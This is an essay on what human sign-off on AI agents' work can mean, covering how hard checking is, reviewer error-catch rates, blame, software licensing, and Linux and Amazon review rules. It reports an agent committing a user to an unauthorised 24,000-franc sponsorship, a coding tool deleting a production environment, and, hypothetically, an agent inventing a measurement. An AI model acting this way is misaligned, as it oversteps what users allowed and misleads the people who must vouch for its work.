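How much a signature on agent work can mean depends heavily on how much effort it takes to check the work, compared with the effort the signer would need to do it. The agent's own effort is a poor basis for comparison, because checking nearly always takes more. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from conversations, reports one comparison in which the first draft of a note on a 15-minute appointment took about a minute. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

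Computer-checked proofs are among the easiest work to check. An agent writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small, well-tested program checks every step. The signer mainly has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the client meant and that the proof adds no assumptions. Lean can list the assumptions a proof uses.

Someone still has to read the statement carefully. Suppose a bank asks an agent to write software for withdrawals and to prove that no account balance ever falls below zero. The agent delivers a 20,000-line proof of a ten-line statement, and Lean accepts it. But the statement records balances as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and in Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. A customer who withdraws $500 from an account holding $300 therefore ends up with a balance of $0. The theorem is true, but the bank has lost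 $200. Someone who knows Lean could find the mistake by reading the ten-line statement, without reading the proof.

Calculations take more work to check, but the signer can often redo them by another method or go back to the source. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses such a task, a brief giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies for the quarter ending 30 June 2026. A checker can find every line needed with nine lookups in the companies' filings. Checking gets harder when the calculation involves choices. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a comparison in which an agent and a human audit each examined 340 statistical claims. They agreed on 86% and disagreed on about 48 claims, and a third check found that both had made errors.

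For the retaining wall in the earlier examples, an engineer can estimate the total push of dry soil in one line. With a wall 4 metres high, soil that weighs 18 kilonewtons per cubic metre, and a pressure coefficient of one third, which is typical for sand, each metre of wall has to resist

½ × ⅓ × 18 × 4² = 48 kilonewtons

If the agent's calculation gives 4.8 and the engineer's gives 48, the engineer has caught a misplaced decimal point in under a minute. But if the agent wrongly assumed that the ground was dry and the engineer's check uses the same assumption, both give 48 and are wrong. Groundwater up to the top of the wall would more than double the force on it. Redoing a calculation tests the arithmetic and perhaps the method, but somebody still has to check the inputs against the site.

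Checking a judgment on open-ended evidence can take as much work as making it. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built a team of three AI agents that rates teaching videos on criteria such as accuracy, pacing and the quality of the examples. To test whether experts could catch the AI's mistakes, they had each expert watch all 12 videos and give 120 scores before seeing the AI's. The experts had to do the full rating task themselves, so checking the AI saved them no work.

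Most large pieces of agent work mix all of these. A feasibility report might contain a cost model that an accountant can recalculate in an afternoon and a recommendation that depends on how the agent weighed 50 interviews. The reviewer's signature covers both, but a reviewer with limited time will be tempted to check the cost model thoroughly and the recommendation hardly at all, because checking the cost model gives clear answers.

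### How many errors do experts find?

Even in work by humans, expert reviewers find fewer errors than most people would expect. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* summarises trials in which researchers planted major errors in scientific papers and sent them to peer reviewers. In one trial, 203 reviewers caught about a third of the ten errors on average, and 68% of them overlooked a mismatch between the paper's results and its conclusions. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training helped only modestly. It would be unreasonable to expect people who review agents' work to do much better.

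In the teaching-video experiment, Dong and colleagues secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They kept 26 changes that a person could verify from the video alone. The 12 experts had university degrees and teaching experience, and had been warned that the AI could be wrong. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores. The conditions were favourable because the experts had already done the job themselves and the errors were large. But quality ratings are partly subjective, so some experts may have found the changed scores reasonable.

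Queen and colleagues gave eight scientists an hour to check a paper based on their agent's work, with planted errors that misrepresented what the code or the logs showed. Four of the scientists had only the paper and the code. They reported 21 problems, only one of which matched a planted error. The other four also had the agent's saved records and an AI audit agent that could search them and answer questions. They reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched planted errors.

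The difference is very large for such a small study, but it doesn't show how much the audit agent contributed. The better-equipped group also had the records, and some of the planted errors may have contradicted only the logs, which the others couldn't see. Some of the remaining reports may also have been correct, since an agent's paper can contain errors that nobody planted. The experiment does show that an hour with just the paper and the code, which is more than many signers would get, was almost useless.

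Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) counted the errors that arose naturally while a team of agents and a human ran three real experiments. The human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the worker agents' errors. Agents often diagnosed problems by reading code and logs, while the human often caught problems that required scientific judgment, particularly by looking at graphs of the results, so a low percentage can include some of the most important catches.

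Experts do better when they review short documents about events they understand. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* examined 50 AI-drafted notes and found six omissions and one invented treatment, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six doctors worked with the draft containing the invented treatment, and all but the least experienced removed it. Doctors who wrote the same notes by hand left out the same items 58% of the time, so the omissions mattered less than they might seem to.

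### When AI helps the reviewer

AI assistance seems most useful when it leads reviewers to evidence they can check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that cites its evidence. Reviewers decided whether the creditor's papers met each legal requirement in debt cases where the person sued had not responded. With the assistant, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88%, and their time per requirement fell by more than a quarter. Their errors about the balance owed when the lender wrote off the debt fell by 62%. The test used the kind of paperwork that Jeffrey Stephan signed without reading, though it did not involve agent work.

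Showing reviewers the AI's reasoning helps less reliably. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who saw a biased answer from a model often kept their first diagnosis or did worse, and seeing the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a related problem in which people defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to corroborate. If that holds for agents, reviewers will tend to trust an agent's work more when it is harder to check.

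AI reviewers can also search for errors on their own. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but all the systems together caught 93. A signer who can afford several AI reviews should probably get them. However, Litvak did not count false alarms, and a list of several hundred suspected errors could itself be too long for the signer to check.

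All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. People also have trouble noticing omissions, according to *For the record*. Adding a second or third AI reviewer therefore protects a signer much better against false statements than against omissions.

AI reviewers can also become less thorough when told that errors are rare. In *Counting the Bandages*, a model checked briefs on company accounts. When the experimenters told it that the drafts were wrong only 3% of the time, it made about seven fewer lookups, and errors got through 17.5 percentage points more often (95% interval 5 to 30). This happened even when they also told it to treat claims about the drafts' track record as unverified. A company can fix this more easily in an AI reviewer than in a person, for example by having ordinary software make all nine lookups every time.

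*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) found that AI reviewers caught technical errors that human reviewers often overlooked but did worse at interpretation. It also predicts that AI will speed the adoption of complex methods that people cannot easily evaluate in full without AI. A signer who lacks the expertise to check such a method can ask a second AI whether it is sound, but cannot independently judge the answer. The signature then depends on the second AI's record of being right about similar work.

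### Does the signature add any information?

A sceptic could argue that these signatures give the reader no information about the work. An engineer who directed a design knows things about it that are not in the drawings, but a manager who cannot check an agent's 200-page report has only the same 200 pages as the client. Signing the report would not correct any of its errors, and the client would learn only whom to blame for them.

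A signature is evidence of quality only if the signer is more likely to sign good work than bad work. Let r be the share of reports that contain a serious error, d the chance that the signer refuses to sign a bad report, and f the chance that the signer refuses a good one. The chance that a signed report is bad is then

r × (1 − d) ÷ [r × (1 − d) + (1 − r) × (1 − f)]

If the signer approves everything, d and f are both zero, and the result is simply r. The same is true of a nervous signer who turns down a fifth of all reports at random, because the good and the bad suffer equally. Now suppose that 10% of reports are bad and the signer is as good at spotting them as the experts who rated teaching videos, with d at 44% and f at 10%. The chance that a signed report is bad falls to

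0.10 × 0.56 ÷ (0.10 × 0.56 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 6.5%

So a signer who misses more than half of the bad reports can still reduce the reader's risk by about a third. The sceptic is right about signers who can't tell good work from bad at all, but many signers will be able to tell some of the time.

The usual reply is that the prospect of blame changes what people agree to sign. A manager who expects to answer for the report may refuse to sign it, narrow the task, or insist on better evidence, such as saved records, tests on past cases or a second opinion. The signature would then be informative even if the manager never found an error in any particular report, because reports from unreliable agents would go unsigned.

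Suppose a consultant earns $2,000 for signing, has a 20% chance of being identified if the report is bad, and would then lose $500,000. Signing pays only if

r × 0.20 × $500,000 < $2,000

or when r is below 2%. If the consultant is free to refuse and thinks about the risk in this way, a signature tells the client that the consultant believes fewer than one in 50 such reports are bad.

That belief is useful only if the consultant has evidence that separates reliable agents from unreliable ones. A record of the agent's earlier work can provide it, even if the consultant can't check the current report. A Qualified Person signs for tablets on much the same basis. But if the consultant's only evidence is the vendor's brochure, the signature adds nothing to the vendor's claims.

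The consultant must also be able to refuse to sign. An employee whose job is to approve whatever the agents produce can't refuse much, or do much to narrow what the signature covers, without looking for other work, so a larger penalty mostly makes their job worse. The penalty must also depend on whether the work was bad. If an insurer or employer always pays without asking questions, even a well-informed signer who is free to refuse has little reason to be selective.

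The reply therefore holds for an independent professional who has evidence about the agent and real exposure to loss, but not for an employee with a queue to clear. It is also largely untested, because the reviewers in the experiments above were looking for errors and did not have to decide whether to sign. The closest evidence comes from the Dutch clawback, which made audit partners more cautious but did not clearly improve audits.

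### Moral crumple zones

If the signature adds no information, the signer's main function may be to take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person takes the blame, which harms their own reputation and protects the system's.

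Elish's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from readings that were wrong. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. The managers had known for weeks about the clogging that began the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. But two weeks after the accident, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed "human error", referring to the operators.

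Elish does not claim that the operators did nothing wrong, or that every automated system produces a scapegoat. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered none. The press blamed the computer. Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents became public slowly, after investigators had already found fault with the manufacturer, and partly because the technicians could not have known about the malfunction.

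A person who signs for an agent's work could easily be in a worse position than the Therac-25 technicians. They may be just as unable to see the fault, but their signature makes it look as if they checked. The public will understand "she approved it" much more easily than an explanation of why her approval could not have caught the fault.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that this problem is widespread in policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government, such as those that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It covers 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency can comply by giving a person a token role. Others let officials override the algorithm, but in most studies people overrode it in the wrong cases. The most demanding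 call for "meaningful" oversight, which generally means that the overseer should understand the algorithm and not rely on it too much. Green finds little evidence that people can do this reliably.

Green also objects that these policies make bad algorithms easier to adopt. An agency can promote an algorithm as more accurate than its staff, then answer critics by pointing out that the staff have the last word. When something goes wrong, the agency can punish the staff. Detroit's police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer.

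The detective was blamed, but the chief should have been too, for choosing to keep using a system that was almost always wrong. A more careful detective would not have made that choice sensible. The case does not clearly show someone taking the blame for an error they couldn't find, because the detective could have investigated properly.

Green also argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own, which would make almost any sign-off hopeless. That seems right for a bare risk score, which comes with no working to inspect, but it is wrong for a computer-checked proof and probably for many calculations. Agents that save their records and cite their sources give a reviewer much more to check than the algorithms Green studied. But the argument is still strong where agents make open-ended judgments.

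Green would shift the burden from the overseer to the agency that chooses the algorithm. Before using it, the agency would have to justify its use in writing, show evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval. This would be slow, and a private company is unlikely to seek public approval for every agent it uses, but the demand for evidence could apply to companies too. An employer who wants a named person to sign for agents' work could first test whether that person catches planted errors, as makers of injectable drugs test their staff with defective vials.

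### What mock jurors thought of radiologists

The reply to the sceptic assumes that blame falls on people who approve bad work. Research on radiologists suggests that ordinary people don't assign it so simply. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 participants. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, such as bleeding in the brain, and decided, as jurors would, whether the radiologist was liable. The experimenters randomly varied whether an AI had also read the scan, what it had found, and whether participants learned its error rate.

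| What participants read about the brain scan | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every row. An AI that agreed with the radiologist made little difference by itself, but one that correctly disagreed made the radiologist look much worse. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) note in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that other American experiments also found lay jurors more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting an AI's advice.

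Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study with 282 participants in which the AI always flagged the scan and the radiologist always missed the bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's warning, nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. That figure fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result, even though the extra reading didn't help the patient.

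These are reactions to short written cases, without lawyers, expert witnesses or jury deliberation, so real verdicts could differ a good deal. If real jurors would react in roughly the same way, the results weaken the reply. Someone who agrees with an agent by signing its faulty report may get some sympathy if the agent's known error rate was low, but a signer who rejects a correct warning can expect less. Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, describes the incentive for radiologists: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Signers who fear being blamed may therefore find it safer to go along with the agent.

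The follow-up is more encouraging because it suggests that people can consider the quality of a check even when the check failed. A signer who forms an independent view first, as the FRC suggests for auditors, may be more likely to find the error and may have a better defence if they miss it.

### Is it fair to punish an error nobody could have found?

Most people think someone can be blamed only if they could have done better. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin applies this to rules that require human oversight, arguing that a regulator who demands a task people cannot reliably perform is in effect "mandating a breach of duty". American courts often judge negligence by asking whether the burden of a precaution was less than the harm it could prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. This test resembles the checking inequality, except that it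 counts the victim's loss instead of the signer's. If no effort could have revealed the error, the burden of the precaution is effectively infinite, and failing to take it was not negligent.

Punishing the signer also wouldn't lead to better checks, since no check would have caught the error. A larger penalty could only make people charge more to sign or refuse to sign.

But many signers could have refused, and refusing may have been right. For those who signed, what they claimed matters. Suppose two consultants sign reports on the same site, and both reports contain a groundwater measurement that an agent invented. The agent left no trace of this, so neither consultant could have discovered it. The first writes that they have verified the data. The second writes that they recalculated the flow rates but could not trace the measurements to a source. The first consultant's statement is false,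 and it would have been just as false if the measurement had happened to be right, so punishing that consultant seems fair. The second accurately told the client what the signature covered.

The client may still have lost money, and somebody should probably pay, though not necessarily the person who deserves punishment. An employer who gave one reviewer 400 reports a day, or a vendor whose agent kept no records, did more than the reviewer to make the error undetectable. If the employer also made signing a condition of the job, it is hard to see why the reviewer should lose a licence over the error.

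In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that courts divide responsibility for harm caused by agents according to who controlled the task, who relied on whom, and where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. The main evidence would be the record of the interaction. California's AB 316 already prevents companies and users from escaping liability just by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

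One of Yao's cases is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed him to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The organisers threatened to bar him when he said he couldn't pay, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Heyneman couldn't have caught the mistake as it happened, but he could have told the agent not to spend any money, or set it up so that it couldn't.

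## Sign-off on agent-written software, where no licence exists

Programmers were among the first to hand large amounts of work to agents, and hardly any of them hold a licence they could lose for a false signature. A programmer who approves a bad program might lose a job, but no licensing board can stop them from approving programs somewhere else. The United States tried to license software engineers, but the attempt mostly failed.

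### The exam that 81 people took

In June 1998, the Texas engineering board became the first in the country to recognise software engineering as a discipline it could license. No exam in the subject existed, so experienced people could qualify through references and at least 12 years of engineering work. Supporters argued that software already controlled aircraft and medical devices, so its designers should owe the public the same duty as bridge designers. A licensed engineer would also have a better reason to refuse when an employer wanted to release something dangerous.

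The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing professionals, opposed licensing software engineers in 1999. It argued that nobody yet agreed on what a software engineer had to know to make software reliable, so a licence would give the public false assurance. The existing engineering licence had also developed around civil engineering. Its general exam would have excluded many excellent programmers because it covered subjects they had never studied.

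Ten state boards eventually asked for a software exam, and NCEES, the council of licensing boards, first offered it in 2013. Only 81 people took it in five sittings, and NCEES dropped it after April 2019. Few programmers needed the licence, because most states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products. The low turnout therefore shows little demand for the licence, but not whether licensing would have improved software.

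The ACM's point about false assurance is stronger when agents write the software. A licensing exam tests what a person knows, but the quality of an agent's program depends on whether that person used the knowledge to check it. Working methods also change within months, too fast for most exam committees to keep up.

The worry that licensing would shut out good programmers matters less now. If agents write the code, a state could license only the people who approve releases of safety-critical software, such as the code in an infusion pump.

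Agents also strengthen the supporters' case for a responsible person. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, points out that when people typed their own code, it was easy to say who wrote it. An agent's code has no human author, so a company has to choose somebody to answer for it. Agents seem to strengthen the case for a named approver more than the case for an exam.

### What programmers sign instead

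In most companies, the nearest thing to a seal is an approval in code review. A programmer or an agent proposes a change, called a pull request on GitHub. Somebody else looks at it and approves it, and then someone merges it into the main copy of the program. The system records who did each step.

Reviewers do more than look for mistakes. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) cites a study of 570 review comments at Microsoft, in which 14% were about defects and 29% about improving the code in other ways. It also cites research on three open-source projects, which found more defects after release in components whose changes had received little discussion in review. This suggests that real review helps, although those components may have differed in other ways. But an approval doesn't show how long the reviewer spent on the change.

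Linux, the operating system kernel that runs most servers and Android phones, has its own form of signature. Contributors end each patch, or proposed change, with a line that begins "Signed-off-by" and gives their name and email address. Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, proposed this in 2004, while the company SCO was claiming that Linux contained its code.

The line certifies a short text called the Developer's Certificate of Origin. The signer states one of three things:

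- They wrote the patch, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's open-source licence.
- They based it on earlier work that, as far as they know, has a suitable licence.
- They received it from somebody who certified one of these statements, and passed it on unchanged.

Maintainers who pass the patch along add their own sign-off lines. *Signed-Off-By Process*, from a Linux Foundation project that uses the same process, describes the purpose as "a clear chain of trust for every patch received."

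In Linux, a "Signed-off-by" line certifies where the code came from, not that it works. Separate lines cover testing and review. "Tested-by" means that the named person ran the patch successfully in some environment. "Reviewed-by" means that they did a technical review and know of no problem that should keep the patch out, though they give no guarantee.

### The Linux rule on AI

At a 2025 summit, the Linux kernel's maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch and that contributors should disclose their use of AI tools. The resulting policy shipped with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*. The current version, *AI Coding Assistants* in the kernel documentation, forbids AI agents to add a "Signed-off-by" line because only humans can legally certify the origin of code. The human who submits a patch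 must review all AI-generated code, check the licensing, sign off on the patch, and take full responsibility for it.

The project's rule on review requires more than the certificate does. A person who signs an agent's patch without reading it might be telling the truth about its origin but would be breaking that rule, and the "Signed-off-by" line would not show that the patch went unread.

The certificate also fits poorly when an agent wrote all of the code, because the signer did not create any of it. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, argues that purely AI-generated code has no copyright in the United States, and that Linux's licence could be hard to enforce if nobody can tell which parts are AI-generated. The courts have not settled this.

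Disclosure has worked badly. At first, contributors who used AI had to add an "Assisted-by" line that named the model and its version. Brauner (2026) replaced the name and version with "LLM" (large language model) in the patch *coding-assistants*, arguing that naming products gave software companies free advertising. Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026) suggested adding what the AI had done, such as design, code or tests, which would have been much more useful to a reviewer.

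In October 2026, the kernel developer Sasha Levin proposed dropping the line altogether. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of 18,533 recent changes carried it, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the requirement and others ignored it. If contributors actually used AI for 40% of changes, then among the 90% without the line, the share made with AI would be

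(40 − 10) ÷ 90 ≈ 33%

so a reviewer who treated an unmarked patch as human work would be wrong a third of the time.

Laurent Pinchart, another developer, replied that clear expectations are worth having even if some people don't follow them. Torvalds objected to any rule against particular tools and said that developers should understand their code, whatever they used to write it. The kernel's current guidance no longer mentions the line. According to a report that LPAR quotes, maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but want the explanation in the accompanying message.

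Torvalds's standard is sensible but harder to verify than the one the project dropped. A maintainer can at least ask a contributor to explain the patch, just as North Carolina's licensing board expects engineers to be able to explain their decisions.

### Who approves AI-assisted changes at Amazon

Amazon's website and shopping app went down for nearly six hours in March 2026. According to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, an internal briefing note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change.

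*Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon told Fortune it did not require such sign-offs. In its own statement, Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools were false, that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

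Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the document, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Treadwell had also written that the company would introduce "controlled friction" into changes to the most critical parts of the shop. The public evidence doesn't show whether Amazon adopted the plan he described in full, in part or not at all.

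NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, in which engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before releasing them. Amazon's cloud business had already made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones that customers use, after an incident in December 2025. Its Kiro coding tool had deleted and recreated an environment, which interrupted a cost calculator for 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls.

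A rule based on how critical the system is seems better than one based on whether AI helped. It doesn't depend on engineers disclosing their use of AI, and such disclosure failed in Linux. It would also be more likely to cover the incident Amazon described, in which a person acted on an AI's advice and there was no AI-written code to inspect.

Either rule can overload the reviewers. Suppose a senior engineer approves changes for six colleagues, and each of them uses agents to produce ten changes a day. At ten minutes a change, the reviews would take

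6 × 10 × 10 = 600 minutes

or ten hours a day. The company would have to spread the reviews among more people, limit the number of changes, or exempt the harmless ones. If it did none of these, the senior engineer would probably start clicking.

### What coding products record

Farrag and Saber examined how the companies that sell coding agents divide responsibility with their customers. They archived 121 items, including the documentation for GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code and the legal terms of seven providers. They followed a change through nine steps, from assigning the task to deploying the result, and asked who may act, who must check, and what record remains.

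The legal terms commonly make the customer responsible for checking what the agent produces. The documentation describes approvals, merges and logs, but Farrag and Saber found no record in it that would show whether the customer had done this checking. GitHub's log, for example, keeps a record for 180 days that someone submitted a review, but has no field for whether the review approved the change or only commented on it.

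GitHub has the clearest rule about who may approve agent-written code. Its Copilot agent cannot approve or merge its own pull requests, and the person who assigned the task cannot give the required approval. Otherwise one employee could ask the agent for a change and then approve it, even at a company that wanted two people to see every change. But a second person is required only if the company has turned on required approvals. If it hasn't, the employee who assigned the task can merge the result alone.

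Other products let an AI approve changes. Cursor's terms make users responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but Cursor also sells a feature that rates the risk of each pull request and approves those below a limit the user sets. The user remains responsible for a change even if nobody has looked at it. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced that administrators could let its AI reviewer approve pull requests too, though the setting is off by default.

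Farrag and Saber list 18 checking mechanisms. Fifteen block the work until the check happens, but customers can switch off or get around 13 of those 15. That flexibility is reasonable in a product that serves both hobbyists and banks, but it means that an outsider who hears that a company uses GitHub learns very little about whether anybody reviews its code.

Farrag and Saber studied documents, so their work doesn't show what teams actually do. They report that later readers refuted five of their eight original claims that something was missing from the documentation, which is a reason for some caution about the missing record of checking. They cite one study of practice, in which researchers inspected 717 pull requests from agents by hand. Among those merged, 15.4% showed explicit involvement by a reviewer and 5.5% showed no visible interaction. Someone may have read the rest carefully without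 leaving a comment.

### Must anyone read the code?

In July 2026, Robert C. Martin, author of the programming manual *Clean Code*, wrote that he no longer read any code his agents produced, because reading it would cancel the productivity he gained from them. Instead he placed the agents under "extreme constraints", including several kinds of tests and quality measures. Seemann notes that Martin has since backed away somewhat from this setup, but the argument it started continues.

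Seemann first asked how Martin could know that the code was correct, then conceded that reading the code had never guaranteed this either. He regards software engineering as making predictions about a program and quickly testing whether they are false, which doesn't require anyone to read the code. He sees no inherent barrier to a process run entirely by language models and thinks it only has to be better than the human one, though he doesn't claim that it already is.

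Majors (2026), a specialist in software reliability, holds a similar position in *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less*. Majors takes automated checking seriously because AI-written code improved so fast, but does not recommend dropping code review now. Majors judges that AI had matched the median engineer on common patterns by the end of 2025. People are also bad at spotting small details and get used to repetition, which fits the evidence that human reviewers caught few dangerous commands.

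Tests and readers tend to find different mistakes. Suppose a shop asks an agent for code that takes 10% off orders of $100 or more. The agent writes a rule for orders above $100, so an order of exactly $100 gets no discount. A tired reader could easily miss this, but a test with a $100 order would catch it every time. Now suppose the code also copies each customer's card number into a log file. Tests of the discount wouldn't detect this, but a reader might notice the extra line at once.

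The agent may write the tests as well as the code. If it misunderstood the request, both could contain the same mistake. Mutation testing, one of Martin's constraints, helps find weak tests. A program introduces small faults into the code, such as changing $100 to $1,000, and reruns the tests. If the tests catch 950 of 1,000 such faults, they are probably good at catching that kind of mistake. But the program can only alter code that exists, so it would not reveal that the agent never wrote the code to end the shop's discount on Sunday. Seemann says the most common mistake in test-driven development, where programmers write tests before the code, is failing to think of a test that is needed.

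The number of passing tests can also mislead. If the shop ran the code on 3,000 random orders and found no errors, it could be 95% confident, by the auditors' rule of thumb, that the error rate was below 0.1%. A shop with a million orders a day could still get almost 1,000 of them wrong each day. Programmers usually pick their test cases by hand, so 3,000 passing tests don't support even that estimate.

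The disagreement therefore depends a lot on whether a team can write down in advance what the program must do and must never do, and on how bad the remaining errors would be. Seemann distinguishes errors that people can put right, such as a miscalculated discount, from those they can't, such as a fatal dose of radiation. Relying on tests seems reasonable for the first kind if the company can quickly undo a release and compensate its customers. For the second kind, it would be hard to justify giving up a reader who might catch even a third of the remaining errors.

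Seemann also asks who will be held responsible for the errors that get through. He imagines a judge telling a programmer that the court cannot send a language model to prison but can sentence the person who signed off on the release. He cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which individual developers took the blame. That is a weak precedent for an honest mistake, because Volkswagen's software was designed to cheat the tests. A programmer who released unread code in good faith would more likely be fired, while the company paid the damages.

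He expects people to "play the odds" anyway. He compares this to Denmark's approval of Tesla's supervised self-driving system in June 2026, which left the driver responsible for the car.

### What a non-reader could truthfully sign

A person who hasn't read the code can still make several true and useful statements about it.

| Statement | Could someone who has not read the code truthfully sign it? |
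|---|---|
| I authorise the release of this version | Yes, if the company has given them that authority |
| This version passed these tests | Yes, if they ran the tests or saw reliable results |
| The tests cover everything the client asked for | Only if they compared the tests with the request |
| I have the right to submit this code | Perhaps, if they know enough about where it came from |
| I know of no serious defect | Yes, but this means little from someone who never looked |
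| I have reviewed this code | No |
| I will answer for the harm it causes | Yes, if they mean it and could pay |

For the discount code, an honest sign-off might state that an agent wrote the code and the tests, that the signer compared the tests with the shop's request, that this version passed all the tests, and that nobody read the code. A shop owner could then decide whether that was good enough for discounts, while a hospital would know to refuse an infusion pump with the same sign-off.

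The owner and the hospital can't learn any of this from an ordinary approval click. If a team has agreed that approval means only that the tests passed, a member who approves unread code isn't rubber-stamping. But a customer who sees a named approver will probably assume this person read the code, so the team would mislead the customer unless it explained what its approvals mean.

The promise to answer for harm requires no knowledge of the code, so it is the easiest statement to make for someone who has not read it. The promise is worth little from a salaried programmer without insurance, who could not repay even one large bank transfer sent to the wrong account.

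## What a credible sign-off for agent work would require

Suppose a construction company's agents design a retaining wall overnight. The wall will stand 4 metres high above a house, and by morning the agents have produced six drawings and 300 pages of calculations. Ruiz, a licensed engineer employed by the company, has to sign the design. She could write a bare certificate:

> Reviewed and approved. A. Ruiz, licensed engineer.

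Or she could write a specific one:

> AI agents produced these drawings and calculations. Before they started, I read the site investigation and chose the type of wall, the loads and the groundwater level. I recalculated by hand whether the wall could slide, tip over, overload the ground or break. I compared all six drawings with the calculations. I checked a random 60 of the other 1,200 calculation steps and found no errors. An AI checker searched all 300 pages for mistakes; its test results are on file. I did not check the cost estimate. My work took 14 hours. A. Ruiz, licensed engineer.

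| What Ruiz writes | What a reader learns | What a board could discipline her for |
|---|---|---|
| "Reviewed and approved" | She was willing to put her name to the design | Careless work, if the board can show that whatever she did was not a proper review |
| She chose the main assumptions | They came from a person who had read about the site | A false statement, if the agents' log shows that they chose them |
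| She recalculated four ways the wall could fail | A second method gave acceptable answers | A false statement, if she has no such calculations |
| She checked 60 of 1,200 other steps | Most of the rest are probably right, but a rare error could remain | Not opening the 60, or hiding an error she found |
| She did not check the cost estimate | Somebody else should | Nothing, unless checking it was part of her job |

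The specific certificate is much easier to enforce. A board could ask Ruiz for her hand calculations at any time, and if she had none, her statement would be false even if the wall never failed. The board could therefore act before a collapse, whereas Missouri's board acted against the Hyatt Regency engineers only after one.

National Law Review's *Attorney Accountability Is the Missing Layer in Legal AI* (2026) proposes something closer to the bare certificate, an "Attorney Approved" mark for AI-drafted legal work that would record who approved it and when. Lawyers would be expected to verify the work first, but a colleague could not tell from the mark how much they had verified. The amount of checking can matter a lot. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer caught a third of the planted wrong figures when allowed one lookup and all of them when allowed nine. People may do better or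 worse, but they could write "reviewed" after either one check or nine.

Describing the checks takes little extra time, but it gives signers a reason to claim as little as possible. Ruiz could check only the spelling and truthfully certify that. A licensing board or client would need to set a minimum list of checks for each kind of work. Under a rule like Missouri's, her seal would also make her responsible for all 300 pages, however little she said she had checked.

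### Involvement before the work starts

Ruiz spends two of her 14 hours on the job before the agents begin. If they assumed dry soil on a wet site, all 300 pages could be consistent with each other and still be wrong. An engineer must be involved this early to have responsible charge, but early involvement would also help with work that doesn't require a license, such as a feasibility report.

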